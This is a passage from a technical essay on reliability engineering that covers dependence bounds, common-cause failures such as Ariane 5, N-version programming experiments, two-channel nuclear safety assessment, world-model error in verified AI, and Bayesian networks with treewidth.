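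The cut bound also applies to the probability that the system works throughout a period, provided the states of the components at different times are associated. Esary and colleagues prove that this condition holds for independent components that are never repaired or whose times to failure and repair are exponentially distributed. If time advances in discrete steps, a component must be at least as likely to be working after a step in which it worked as after one in which it was down.

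### When failures compete

Negative association reverses the inequalities. *Negative Association of Random Variables*, by Joag-Dev and Proschan, studies variables for which two nondecreasing functions never have positive covariance if they depend on separate groups of components. The groups must be separate because a variable's covariance with itself is never negative. The product of the components' failure probabilities is then an upper bound on the probability that they all fail, which is the bound needed for a redundant system. The product of their probabilities of working is also an upper bound on the probability that they all work, so it can overstate the reliability of a series system.

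Negative association arises when components compete for a fixed supply of failures. *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023) gives the example of a lottery, in which one ticket's win rules out the others. Sampling without replacement has the same effect. Suppose a lot of 3,000 parts contains exactly three defective ones, and each barrier receives one part at random. Each barrier then has a defective part with probability 10⁻³, and all three do with probability

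(3/3,000) × (2/2,999) × (1/2,998), or about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is below the independent value of 10⁻⁹.

This result depends on knowing the number of defective parts. If one lot in a thousand is entirely defective and all the others are perfect, each part is still defective with probability 10⁻³, but all three barriers also fail together with probability 10⁻³. An argument for negative dependence within one lot, day or production run does not cover variation between lots, days or runs, which often adds positive dependence.

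### Why a fitted copula is not a certificate

When analysts have no more direct evidence about dependence, they often fit a model such as a copula, which describes how variables depend on one another separately from their marginal distributions. An analyst can choose a family of copulas, estimate its parameters from data and combine the fitted copula with the marginals to calculate any joint probability. Iskandar recommends a copula only where the analyst can defend that choice, and otherwise considers every joint distribution consistent with the marginals.

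The three barriers show what can go wrong with a fitted model. A one-factor Gaussian copula gives each barrier a score that combines two normally distributed random quantities, one shared by all the barriers and one specific to that barrier. A barrier fails if its score passes a threshold. If each barrier fails with probability 10⁻³ and each pair fails together with probability 10⁻⁵, the correlation between the scores must be about 0.25. The fitted model then gives a probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ that all three barriers fail, which is about a third of the 10⁻⁶ target and so seems to meet it.

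However, a single event that disables all three barriers with probability 10⁻⁵ is consistent with the same marginal and pairwise probabilities. If such an event exists, the true failure probability is about thirty times the fitted value and ten times the target. More data on single barriers and pairs would not show whether it does. The model's estimate for all three barriers failing together comes from assuming a Gaussian copula, and nobody has tested that assumption.

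Bhardwaj and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulation. In their example, three components each succeed with probability 0.6, and any two both succeed with probability 0.465. Under a Gaussian copula, all three succeed with probability 0.392. If only the single and pairwise probabilities are known, the linear program allows any value from 0.330 to 0.465. They drew data from the distribution that gives 0.330, fitted a Gaussian copula, and calculated a lower bound meant to lie below the true value in 95% of cases.

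With 250 observations, the bound was valid in only 36% of the simulated data sets, and with 2,000 observations in 1%. It was valid less often with more data because the margin for sampling error shrank while the gap between 0.392 and 0.330 stayed the same. When the data came from the Gaussian copula, the bound was valid in 94% to 96% of cases, so the calculation itself was sound. The linear program, which Bhardwaj and colleagues also use to certify pipelines of AI agents, gave a valid bound in all 1,600 simulated data sets.

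A fitted copula can still help an analyst explore a design or choose which joint failures to measure. To get a certified bound from it, the analyst would have to prove that the true dependence belongs to the chosen family, or bound the error if it does not.

### The cost of measuring joint failures

The alternative is to run the components together and count joint failures. If the components fail jointly with probability q in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no joint failure in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᑫ. This falls to 5% when nq is about 3, so a tester needs about 3/q trials without a joint failure to claim with 95% confidence that the joint failure probability is below q.

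| Joint probability to be ruled out | Trials without a joint failure | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 35 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 95 years |

Observing one joint failure raises the required number of trials to about 4.7/q. The trials must also resemble real use, because trials without storms can't measure how often storms disable two barriers at once.

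If all three barriers can run together, counting triple failures directly is better than counting pairs. Three million trials without a triple failure certify the target of 10⁻⁶. Independent barriers would almost certainly pass this test, since the expected number of triple failures is only 0.003. Over the same number of trials, one particular pair would be expected to fail together three times even under independence, and the chance of seeing no such failure would be only 5%. Pairwise tests make sense mainly when the whole system cannot be run at once.

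*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to observe a failure in flight software that meets such requirements. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. The first failure would therefore take about 1.1 million years to appear with one copy of the system running, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

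Reliability growth models extrapolate from a program's improvement as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear in testing.

Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that redundant programs fail independently at very low probabilities. To show that two programs fail together with probability below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs as many trials as for a single program with that failure probability. If independence could be assumed, three programs that each fail with probability 10⁻³ would need only a few thousand tests each.

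Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

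### What prior beliefs can add

Bayesian methods can combine test results with other evidence, such as a proof that two programs share no code. Without such evidence, they help little. If an assessor first treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is only one half.

In 2011 Peter Bishop and colleagues developed a more cautious approach, in which the assessor states only one prior belief and assumes the worst case consistent with it. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a joint failure is impossible and has no view on its probability otherwise. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief falls on whichever probability gives the highest expected joint failure probability after the tests. After n trials without a joint failure, that expected probability is at most about 0.039/n. Treating all joint probabilities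 as equally likely gives about 1/n, so the prior belief reduces the testing needed for a given bound by a factor of about 25.

Reaching an expected joint probability of 10⁻⁶ would take about 39,000 trials, and reaching 10⁻⁹ would take about 39 million. These probabilities are averages over the assessor's beliefs, not 95% confidence limits. The number of trials also depends heavily on the assessor's initial 90% confidence that joint failure is impossible. If that confidence is only 50%, the number rises about sevenfold. This prior belief has to come from an argument about the design, because the tests cannot supply it.

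In 2012 Littlewood and John Rushby described a case where failure probabilities can be multiplied without joint tests. Suppose one program fails on a given demand with probability 10⁻³, and a second, simpler program contains any fault with probability 10⁻³. Both can fail only if the first fails and the second contains a fault. Whether the second contains a fault is settled before the demand arrives, so these two events are independent if their probabilities are known, and the probability that both programs fail is at most 10⁻⁶.

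In practice, neither value is known exactly, and the same mistake could affect both. Suppose the developers misread the requirements with probability 10⁻³, and that a misreading always leaves a fault in the second program and makes the first fail on one demand in ten. The two overall figures can still be 10⁻³ each, but both programs may fail together with probability 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the target.

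## How common causes defeat redundancy

A common cause is a single condition that makes several components fail together, such as a flood, a power cut, a bad batch of parts, a technician who makes the same mistake on every valve, or a misreading of the requirements that leaves faults in two programs. When each component's failure probability is fixed, common causes don't make a series system more likely to fail, but even a rare one can account for almost all of a redundant system's failure probability.

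### Two identical units on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after engine ignition began, then broke up and exploded. It steered using data from an inertial reference system, which measures orientation and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one in control and the other running alongside as a backup.

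Both units tried to convert a 64-bit number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The number exceeded 32,767, the largest value the integer could hold, so the conversion caused an error. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

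The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it allowed an interrupted countdown to restart quickly. Ariane 4 gained horizontal velocity more slowly than Ariane 5, so the number had stayed within range. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody tested the units against that trajectory.

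Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the fault is a random hardware failure, because the other unit is probably still healthy. On this flight, the rule switched off two healthy units. Adding more copies would not have helped, since each would have received the same velocity and made the same error.

### The beta factor

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include common causes in a calculation. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every copy, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each component fails with probability p, then n copies all fail with probability of about

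βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Adding copies shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. For p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.05:

| Copies | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 10⁻³⁰ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The second copy makes failure about twenty times less likely, but adding more copies cannot bring the probability below 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is fifty times the target of 10⁻⁶. The three barriers can meet that target only if β is at most about 0.001.

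Official guidance can rule out a value this low. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite a recommendation that assessors of British civil nuclear systems not accept claims below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. For barriers that each fail with probability 10⁻³, that limit corresponds to β = 0.01, ten times what the target allows.

Failure records are also unlikely to establish a small β. To claim with 95% confidence that β is below 0.001, an analyst would need about 3,000 failures of one barrier, none of them shared with the other barriers. Collecting these would take about three million demands, as many as it would take to certify the joint failure probability directly. Engineers therefore usually take β from records of similar equipment, or estimate it from design features such as physical separation. The result is an estimate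 rather than a certified bound, unless someone can prove an upper limit on β.

A value of β can also become wrong when engineers improve the components. Suppose they halve the probability that each barrier above fails independently. Each barrier's total failure probability drops from 10⁻³ to 5.25 × 10⁻⁴, but the common cause still has probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, so β rises from 0.05 to about 0.095. An analyst who kept the old β would calculate a joint failure probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about half the true value.

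The alpha-factor model also covers causes that disable some but not all of the copies. It groups failure events by the number of components involved and records each group's share of events. Suppose 95% of events involve one of the three barriers, 3% involve two and 2% involve all three. The average event then disables 1.07 barriers. The expected number of failed barriers per demand is 0.003, so the probability of an event is about 0.003 / 1.07, or 0.0028. The probability that all three barriers fail is 2% of that, or about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵.

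In the same records, about 11% of each barrier's failures happen together with the failure of at least one other barrier. If the analyst used this share as β, the beta-factor model would count every shared failure as a triple failure and give 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, twice the alpha-factor result. For a system that fails when two of three units fail, the beta-factor model again gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is too low compared with the alpha-factor result of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

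### Why separately written programs fail together

On Ariane 5, both units ran the same program. An obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and the system uses the majority output. The teams should make different mistakes, so one might expect the programs to fail independently.

A program can have a failure probability even though an input that makes it fail once will usually do so every time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that the randomness comes from the inputs. Nobody knows which input will come next or whether the program will handle it correctly.

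Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, use this idea to show why independent teams do not produce independent failures. They imagine a population of programmers who could have written the program. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the proportion of these programmers whose program would fail on x. On a random input, a randomly chosen program fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty.

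Now choose two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which cannot be negative and is zero only if inputs are equally difficult with probability one. Two programs chosen this way therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, whenever some inputs are harder than others.

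Suppose 1% of inputs defeat each program with probability 0.1, and the rest never cause a failure. One program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, but two fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the independent value. If the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second fails with probability 0.1. The size of the effect depends on how concentrated the difficulty is:

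| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a hard input defeats a program | One fails | Two fail | Three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

Testing single programs would give the same failure probability in every row. In the third row, each extra program makes joint failure ten times less likely, so four programs would meet the target. In the last row, extra programs don't make joint failure any less likely. The beta-factor model lies between these cases, because it is equivalent to having a few inputs that make every copy fail and the same small difficulty for all other inputs.

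Voting can even make the system worse. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it with probability 0.648, and this probability approaches 1 as the number of programs N grows. The failure probability in Eckhardt and Lee's formula for majority voting therefore approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of the population fails, plus half the share on which exactly half fails.

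All these probabilities are averages over the programs that could have been written. The two programs a system uses may fail on entirely different inputs or on exactly the same ones. The model therefore explains why independence is a poor assumption, but it does not give a certified bound for a particular pair.

The same reasoning applies to hardware, with operating conditions in place of inputs. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* builds on a hardware model by Hughes in which a component's failure probability varies with its environment. If each of the three barriers fails with probability 0.1 during storms, which make up 1% of the time, and never fails otherwise, all three fail together with probability 10⁻⁵. An analyst who knows about the storms can model them as a variable, but an unrecognised condition raises the probability of joint failure just as much.

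### Forcing the programs to differ

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered programs written by different methods, such as different languages or algorithms. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both programs fail becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

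The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, programs developed with the two methods fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose each method has its own set of hard inputs, making up 1% of all inputs, and its program fails on each of them with probability 0.1. If the two sets do not overlap, the programs never fail together, although each fails with probability 10⁻³. If half of each set overlaps, they fail together with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵. This probability falls to 10⁻⁶ or below only if the overlap is at most 1% of each set, which is the overlap expected by chance.

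According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the Eckhardt–Lee result is the worst case even when the covariance is positive. More precisely, the probability that a program from method A and one from method B both fail is at most the geometric mean of the joint failure probabilities for two programs from A and for two from B. If those two probabilities are equal, mixing the methods cannot make joint failure more likely. If one method is much better, however, two programs from that method may be safer than a mixture.

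Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to divide methods among the programs in some systems where only one program has to work. For a two-out-of-three vote, they found no simple rule that avoids conditions nobody can check in practice. An assessor claiming a joint failure probability faces a similar problem, because they must know the covariance to within about 10⁻⁶ and nobody can observe the difficulty functions directly.

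### The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (journal version 1986). They found that the programs were very reliable individually but failed together substantially more often than expected.

Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for deciding whether to launch a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test inputs, and the experimenters then ran it on one million more, chosen to resemble real use. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 0.9% of inputs. At the 99% confidence level, the experimenters rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

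Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result, arguing that the programmers had followed a casual process, that the testing was inadequate and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment, six programs written in six languages had 82 known faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair. They concluded that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults behind the earlier result.

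Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults could not settle the question. Voting depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and many of the joint failures in their experiment came from different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested its programs for independent failures. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification limited diversity by prescribing so much of the design, while their own six-page specification left the choice of algorithms to the programmers.

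A further experiment, led by David Eckhardt at NASA, provides stronger evidence than either side's arguments about method. Four universities produced 20 programs using a process close to UCLA's, and John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. This team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes the research question, and Knight and Leveson summarise the results.

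| | Knight–Leveson experiment | NASA experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 20 |
| Inputs in simulated use | 1,000,000 | 921,000 |
| Average failure probability of one program | 0.0007 | 0.006 |
| Average failure probability of three programs voting | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| The same, if failures were independent | at most about 0.0000015 | at most about 0.00011 |

The last row uses the fact that the average product of two different programs' failure probabilities cannot exceed the square of the overall average. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, voting made failure about 18 times less likely, but the voting system still failed at least 20 times as often as it would have if the programs had failed independently. In the NASA experiment, voting made failure 30 times less likely, and the resulting failure probability was only about twice the highest value consistent with independence. Both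 experiments rejected independence, but the amount of dependence differed so much between them that neither gives a safe value to use for another system.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their task. Programs by professionals might behave differently, although one participant with more than ten years' professional experience wrote a program whose failures were correlated with those of a student who had none. Whether programs fail independently has become a practical question again because language models make it easy to produce extra versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many programs written from one specification. Versions written by similar models may also share mistakes.

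### When one channel may be perfect

An assessor can sometimes multiply two probabilities without testing the programs together. This idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Britain with two protection systems, or channels, that can each shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. Its original target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, but regulators accepted 10⁻³ after an analysis showed that the risk would still be tolerable. The second channel is simple and hard-wired, so an assessor might reasonably believe that its design has no faults.

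Littlewood and Rushby call the simple channel, B, perfect if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it was in use. They ignore random hardware failures, which can be added separately. If the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand with probability pA and B is imperfect with probability pB, the system fails with probability at most pA × pB, which was 10⁻⁶ in the previous section's example. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

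Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities gives the wrong answer because a hard demand makes both channels more likely to fail. Whether B is imperfect, however, is fixed by its design and does not depend on the demand. Using B's probability of imperfection therefore replaces its difficulty function in Littlewood and Miller's formula with a constant, which has zero covariance with anything.

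The drawback is that an assessor has to argue for perfection, which is harder than arguing for a low failure probability. A program with one fault that appears once in a billion demands is very reliable but still imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel. They also think realistic random testing can support claims of failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ for the complex channel.

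### Doubts about both channels

The previous section's example of misread requirements showed that multiplying the two channels' probabilities can understate the risk a hundredfold when one mistake may affect both channels. The same problem arises in an assessor's beliefs. If channel A fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements and become less confident that channel B is perfect. This shared doubt raises the average of pA × pB above the product of the two averages, just as difficult inputs do for two programs.

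Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by giving the shared doubt its own probability, C. They make the cautious assumption that if a common fault exists, A always fails and B is always imperfect. If C covers all the dependence between the assessor's beliefs about the two channels, the system's failure probability is at most

C + PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average probabilities that A fails and that B is imperfect. In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻², which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering both PA and PB to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵, ten times the target.

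They think that the probability of a genuine common-cause fault could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷ in a well-designed system. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C because C must also cover any other dependence between the assessor's beliefs. Meeting the target would require a strong argument for a much smaller value of C.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, do not assume that the beliefs are independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of the paper's results as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴. By Boole's bound for a series system, applied to claims instead of components, the probability that at least one claim is false is at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, however the two beliefs depend on each other. The assessor can therefore be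 at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

Both claims could be false together with probability 0.05, and if the assessor has no view on the failure probabilities when a claim is false, the system might then fail on every demand. The average failure probability could be as high as about 0.05, even though the assessor is 85% confident that the true value is below 10⁻⁸. To bound the average near 10⁻⁶ in this way, the assessor would need almost complete confidence in at least one claim, or further evidence about what happens when the claims are false.

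Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the requirement of perfection in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. They require channel B only to be "quasi-perfect", meaning that its failure probability is too small to matter in practice. If that probability is at most ε, the bound on the system becomes ε plus the product of pA and the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. With ε = 10⁻⁹, the added ε hardly affects a target of 10⁻⁶. Quasi-perfection is easier to support than perfection, but the assessor's beliefs about the two channels may still depend on each other.

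### One world model behind every contract

Formal proof can provide strong evidence that channel B is perfect, but Littlewood and Rushby point out that a valid proof does not guarantee perfection. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. If both channels rely on the same specification, an error in it is a common cause of failure that no check against the specification can find.

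In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one judged healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the one in charge could no longer send anything. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The fuel control and the warning therefore both failed because they relied on the same mistaken way of judging a computer's health.

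A monitor that checks a component against its requirements would have the same weakness. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring the safety properties of the whole system instead, such as whether each tank holds enough fuel. This helps only if the people who define those properties have not made the same mistake as those who wrote the requirements.

Component contracts all share a common cause of failure, an error in the model used to prove them. In the guaranteed safe AI proposal, for instance, the verifier proves every property relative to one world model. That world model determines which environments each component must cope with, how the components affect one another and what counts as a failure. If it leaves out a physical effect or a way for people to intervene, every proof can be correct while every bound is wrong for the real system. In the beta-factor model, β is 1 for such an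 error.

The bound for two channels has a direct counterpart here. Let B be the certified bound on the failure probability if the world model is right, and let d be the assessor's probability that it contains an error that could invalidate the bound. The probability of failure in the real world is then at most

d + B.

With B = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10⁻³, the total is 0.001001, and a proof that reduced B to zero would lower it by only about 0.1%. Not every model error leads to an accident, so this total may be far too pessimistic. But if only one in a hundred did, model error would still contribute 10⁻⁵, ten times the target.

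Proving the bound again with a second program protects against mistakes in the proof but not against errors in the world model. Commissioning a second model from a separate team could help, just as forcing programs to differ can. But an effect that one team overlooks is probably hard to notice, so the other team may overlook it too. An assessor therefore cannot multiply the two teams' probabilities of error without evidence that the errors are independent.

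Contracts at least require engineers to write down their assumptions. The Ariane 5 inquiry criticised the specification of the guidance units for omitting their operating limits, and found that stating them would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory. But a written assumption reveals a conflict only if engineers compare it with the true conditions. The units would have passed a check against a shared model that contained Ariane 4's trajectory.

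Tests under real conditions can find errors that all the proofs share, because their results do not depend on the model. The Ariane 5 engineers tested the complete flight with software simulations in place of the guidance units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in assuming that tests of the units alone, or their earlier use on Ariane 4, had been enough. It concluded that a ground test of the units with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the fault. One such test could have been enough because the units were certain to fail on that trajectory, but a model error that causes an accident once in a million demands would probably go undetected in thousands of realistic tests.

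## Splitting a model along its shared variables

A common cause makes it wrong to multiply the components' marginal failure probabilities, because each marginal is an average over good and bad conditions. An analyst who knows the cause can treat it as a variable, find each component's failure probability at each of its values, multiply these probabilities within each value, and only then average the products.

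### Contracts for each value of a shared cause

Let C be the shared cause, with values such as "storm" and "normal". The barriers' failures are conditionally independent given C if they are independent once C has a fixed value. If barrier i fails with probability fᵢ(c) when C = c, then

P(all three fail) = Σ P(c) × f₁(c) × f₂(c) × f₃(c),

where the sum runs over the values of C. A conditional contract is a component contract stated separately for each value of the shared variable, for example "this barrier fails with probability at most 0.5 in a storm and at most 0.00095 otherwise". Upper limits are enough, because the sum never falls when one of the fᵢ(c) rises.

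Suppose storms have probability 10⁻⁴ and each barrier fails with probability 0.5 in a storm. To keep each barrier's overall failure probability at 10⁻³, its failure probability in normal conditions must be about 9.5 × 10⁻⁴.

| | Storm | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the condition | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| One barrier fails | 0.5 | 0.00095 |
| All three fail | 0.125 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Contribution to the total | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

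The total is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the marginals would give 10⁻⁹, which is 12,500 times too low, and the Fréchet bound of 10⁻³ is 80 times too high. Storms account for only 5% of a single barrier's failures but for 99.99% of the triple failures, so tests of single barriers would barely register them. (The beta-factor model is the special case in which the bad condition makes every barrier fail for certain.)

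The system misses its target of 10⁻⁶ by a factor of 12.5. To meet it, the engineers could reduce the probability of exposure to a storm to just under 8 × 10⁻⁶, or strengthen each barrier until it fails in at most 21% of storms. They could also add barriers, but each extra one only halves the total, so they would need seven barriers in all. Making the barriers more reliable in normal conditions would achieve almost nothing.

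Conditional contracts also avoid the error in the asynchronous rule, which arose only when the contracts had assumptions. Fixing the value of C makes it part of each barrier's model, so the contract needs no probabilistic assumption about C. If fᵢ(c) holds under every scheduler and the barriers share no actions, the product is valid even if one scheduler controls all three. In the earlier example, a power supply failed with probability 0.1 and caused two components to fail. Conditional contracts give the true value, 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, whereas the faulty rule gave 0.01.

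But identifying the cause does not lower the bound by itself. Without conditional independence, the analyst can use only the Fréchet bound within each condition, and the total is 0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.00095 = 10⁻³, the same as the original bound. The analyst has to justify independence in normal conditions as well as in storms, because multiplying the probabilities in normal conditions lowers the bound there from 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

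### What an unlisted cause adds

The list of causes may be incomplete. Let r be an upper limit on the probability that some unlisted cause is at work, and suppose the conditional contracts hold whenever no such cause is. A triple failure then happens either with an unlisted cause, which has probability at most r, or without one, so

P(all three fail) ≤ r + Σ P(c) × f₁(c) × f₂(c) × f₃(c).

The bound includes r in full because nobody can write a contract for undescribed conditions. With r = 10⁻⁵, the bound for the three barriers is 2.25 × 10⁻⁵. Moving the barriers indoors, where storms cannot reach them, would reduce it to just over 10⁻⁵, and no further improvement to the barriers could bring it below r. Littlewood and Rushby's allowance for shared doubt about two channels also limited how low their bound could go.

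Listing another cause moves its probability out of r and into the sum, where it adds less to the bound if the barriers sometimes survive that cause. Listing a cause without a contract for it does not lower the bound. If the analyst knows that storms have probability 10⁻⁴ but not how the barriers behave in them, storms still contribute the full 10⁻⁴.

To certify the target, the analyst needs evidence that r is below 10⁻⁶. Operating records can reveal an unlisted cause early, for instance when two barriers fail on the same day. But ruling out such causes from records alone would take as many demands as testing directly for triple failures.

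### Bayesian networks and variable elimination

Real systems have many shared variables, some of which influence others. A Bayesian network represents each variable as a node in a graph whose arrows never form a cycle. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Given its parents, each variable is independent of all other variables except those it influences, directly or indirectly. The probability of any complete combination of values is therefore the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given its parents' values.

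The barriers and the storm, C, form a small network with an arrow from C to each barrier. With thirty barriers and one yes-or-no cause, the model needs 61 numbers, one for the cause and two for each barrier. A table of the joint distribution would need about 2.1 billion. If the graph is right and the contracts state exact probabilities, splitting the model this way gives an exact result.

Variable elimination calculates probabilities from a network without building the joint table. It removes one variable at a time by multiplying all the tables that contain the variable, then summing over its values. This leaves a new table over the other variables in those tables.

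The order of removal strongly affects table size. Removing the thirty barriers first keeps every table to at most two variables, the cause and one barrier, whereas removing the cause first produces a table that covers all thirty barriers and has 1.07 billion entries.

A chain is the easiest case. An earlier example had 1,000 time steps, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, and 90% of the failures at one step were still present at the next. If each step depends on the past only through the step before it, a working system fails at the next step with probability 10⁻¹⁰, because only a tenth of the failures at any step are new. The joint distribution has about 10³⁰¹ combinations, but a program can carry forward a single number, the probability that nothing has failed so far, and multiply it by 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ at each step. After 999 multiplications, the probability of at least one failure is 1.009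 × 10⁻⁷. The tree bound agrees with this to within one part in twenty million.

At the other extreme, suppose each of thirty components directly affects every other. Whichever variable is eliminated first, its table covers all thirty and has 1.07 billion entries. Twenty more components would raise this to about 10¹⁵.

### Treewidth

Treewidth measures where a model falls between these extremes. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) defines it for a Bayesian network by first joining any two parents of the same variable and dropping the directions of the arrows. The next step is to cover the resulting graph with overlapping groups of variables, arranged in a tree, so that:

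- every variable belongs to at least one group;
- any two joined variables appear together in some group;
- the groups that contain a given variable are connected to one another in the tree.

The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. For variables with two values, a treewidth of w means the largest table has 2ʷ⁺¹ entries.

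| Model | Variables | Treewidth | Largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1,000 | 1 | 4 |
| One cause with 1,000 effects | 1,001 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 × 10 grid, neighbours joined | 100 | 10 | 2,048 |
| 30 × 30 grid, neighbours joined | 900 | 30 | 2.1 billion |
| Every pair joined | 30 | 29 | 1.07 billion |

*Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) concludes that the number of variables is not the limiting factor in exact calculation, and advises checking the treewidth before turning to approximate methods. Efficient exact calculation seems to require a low treewidth, according to a result cited in *Uncertainty Reasoning for Probabilistic Petri Nets via Bayesian Networks* (2020).

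A sparse graph can have a high treewidth. According to *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012), a random graph almost certainly has a treewidth proportional to its number of nodes once the number of edges exceeds a fixed multiple of the number of nodes. Engineered systems often have a lower treewidth because their designers limit the connections between subsystems.

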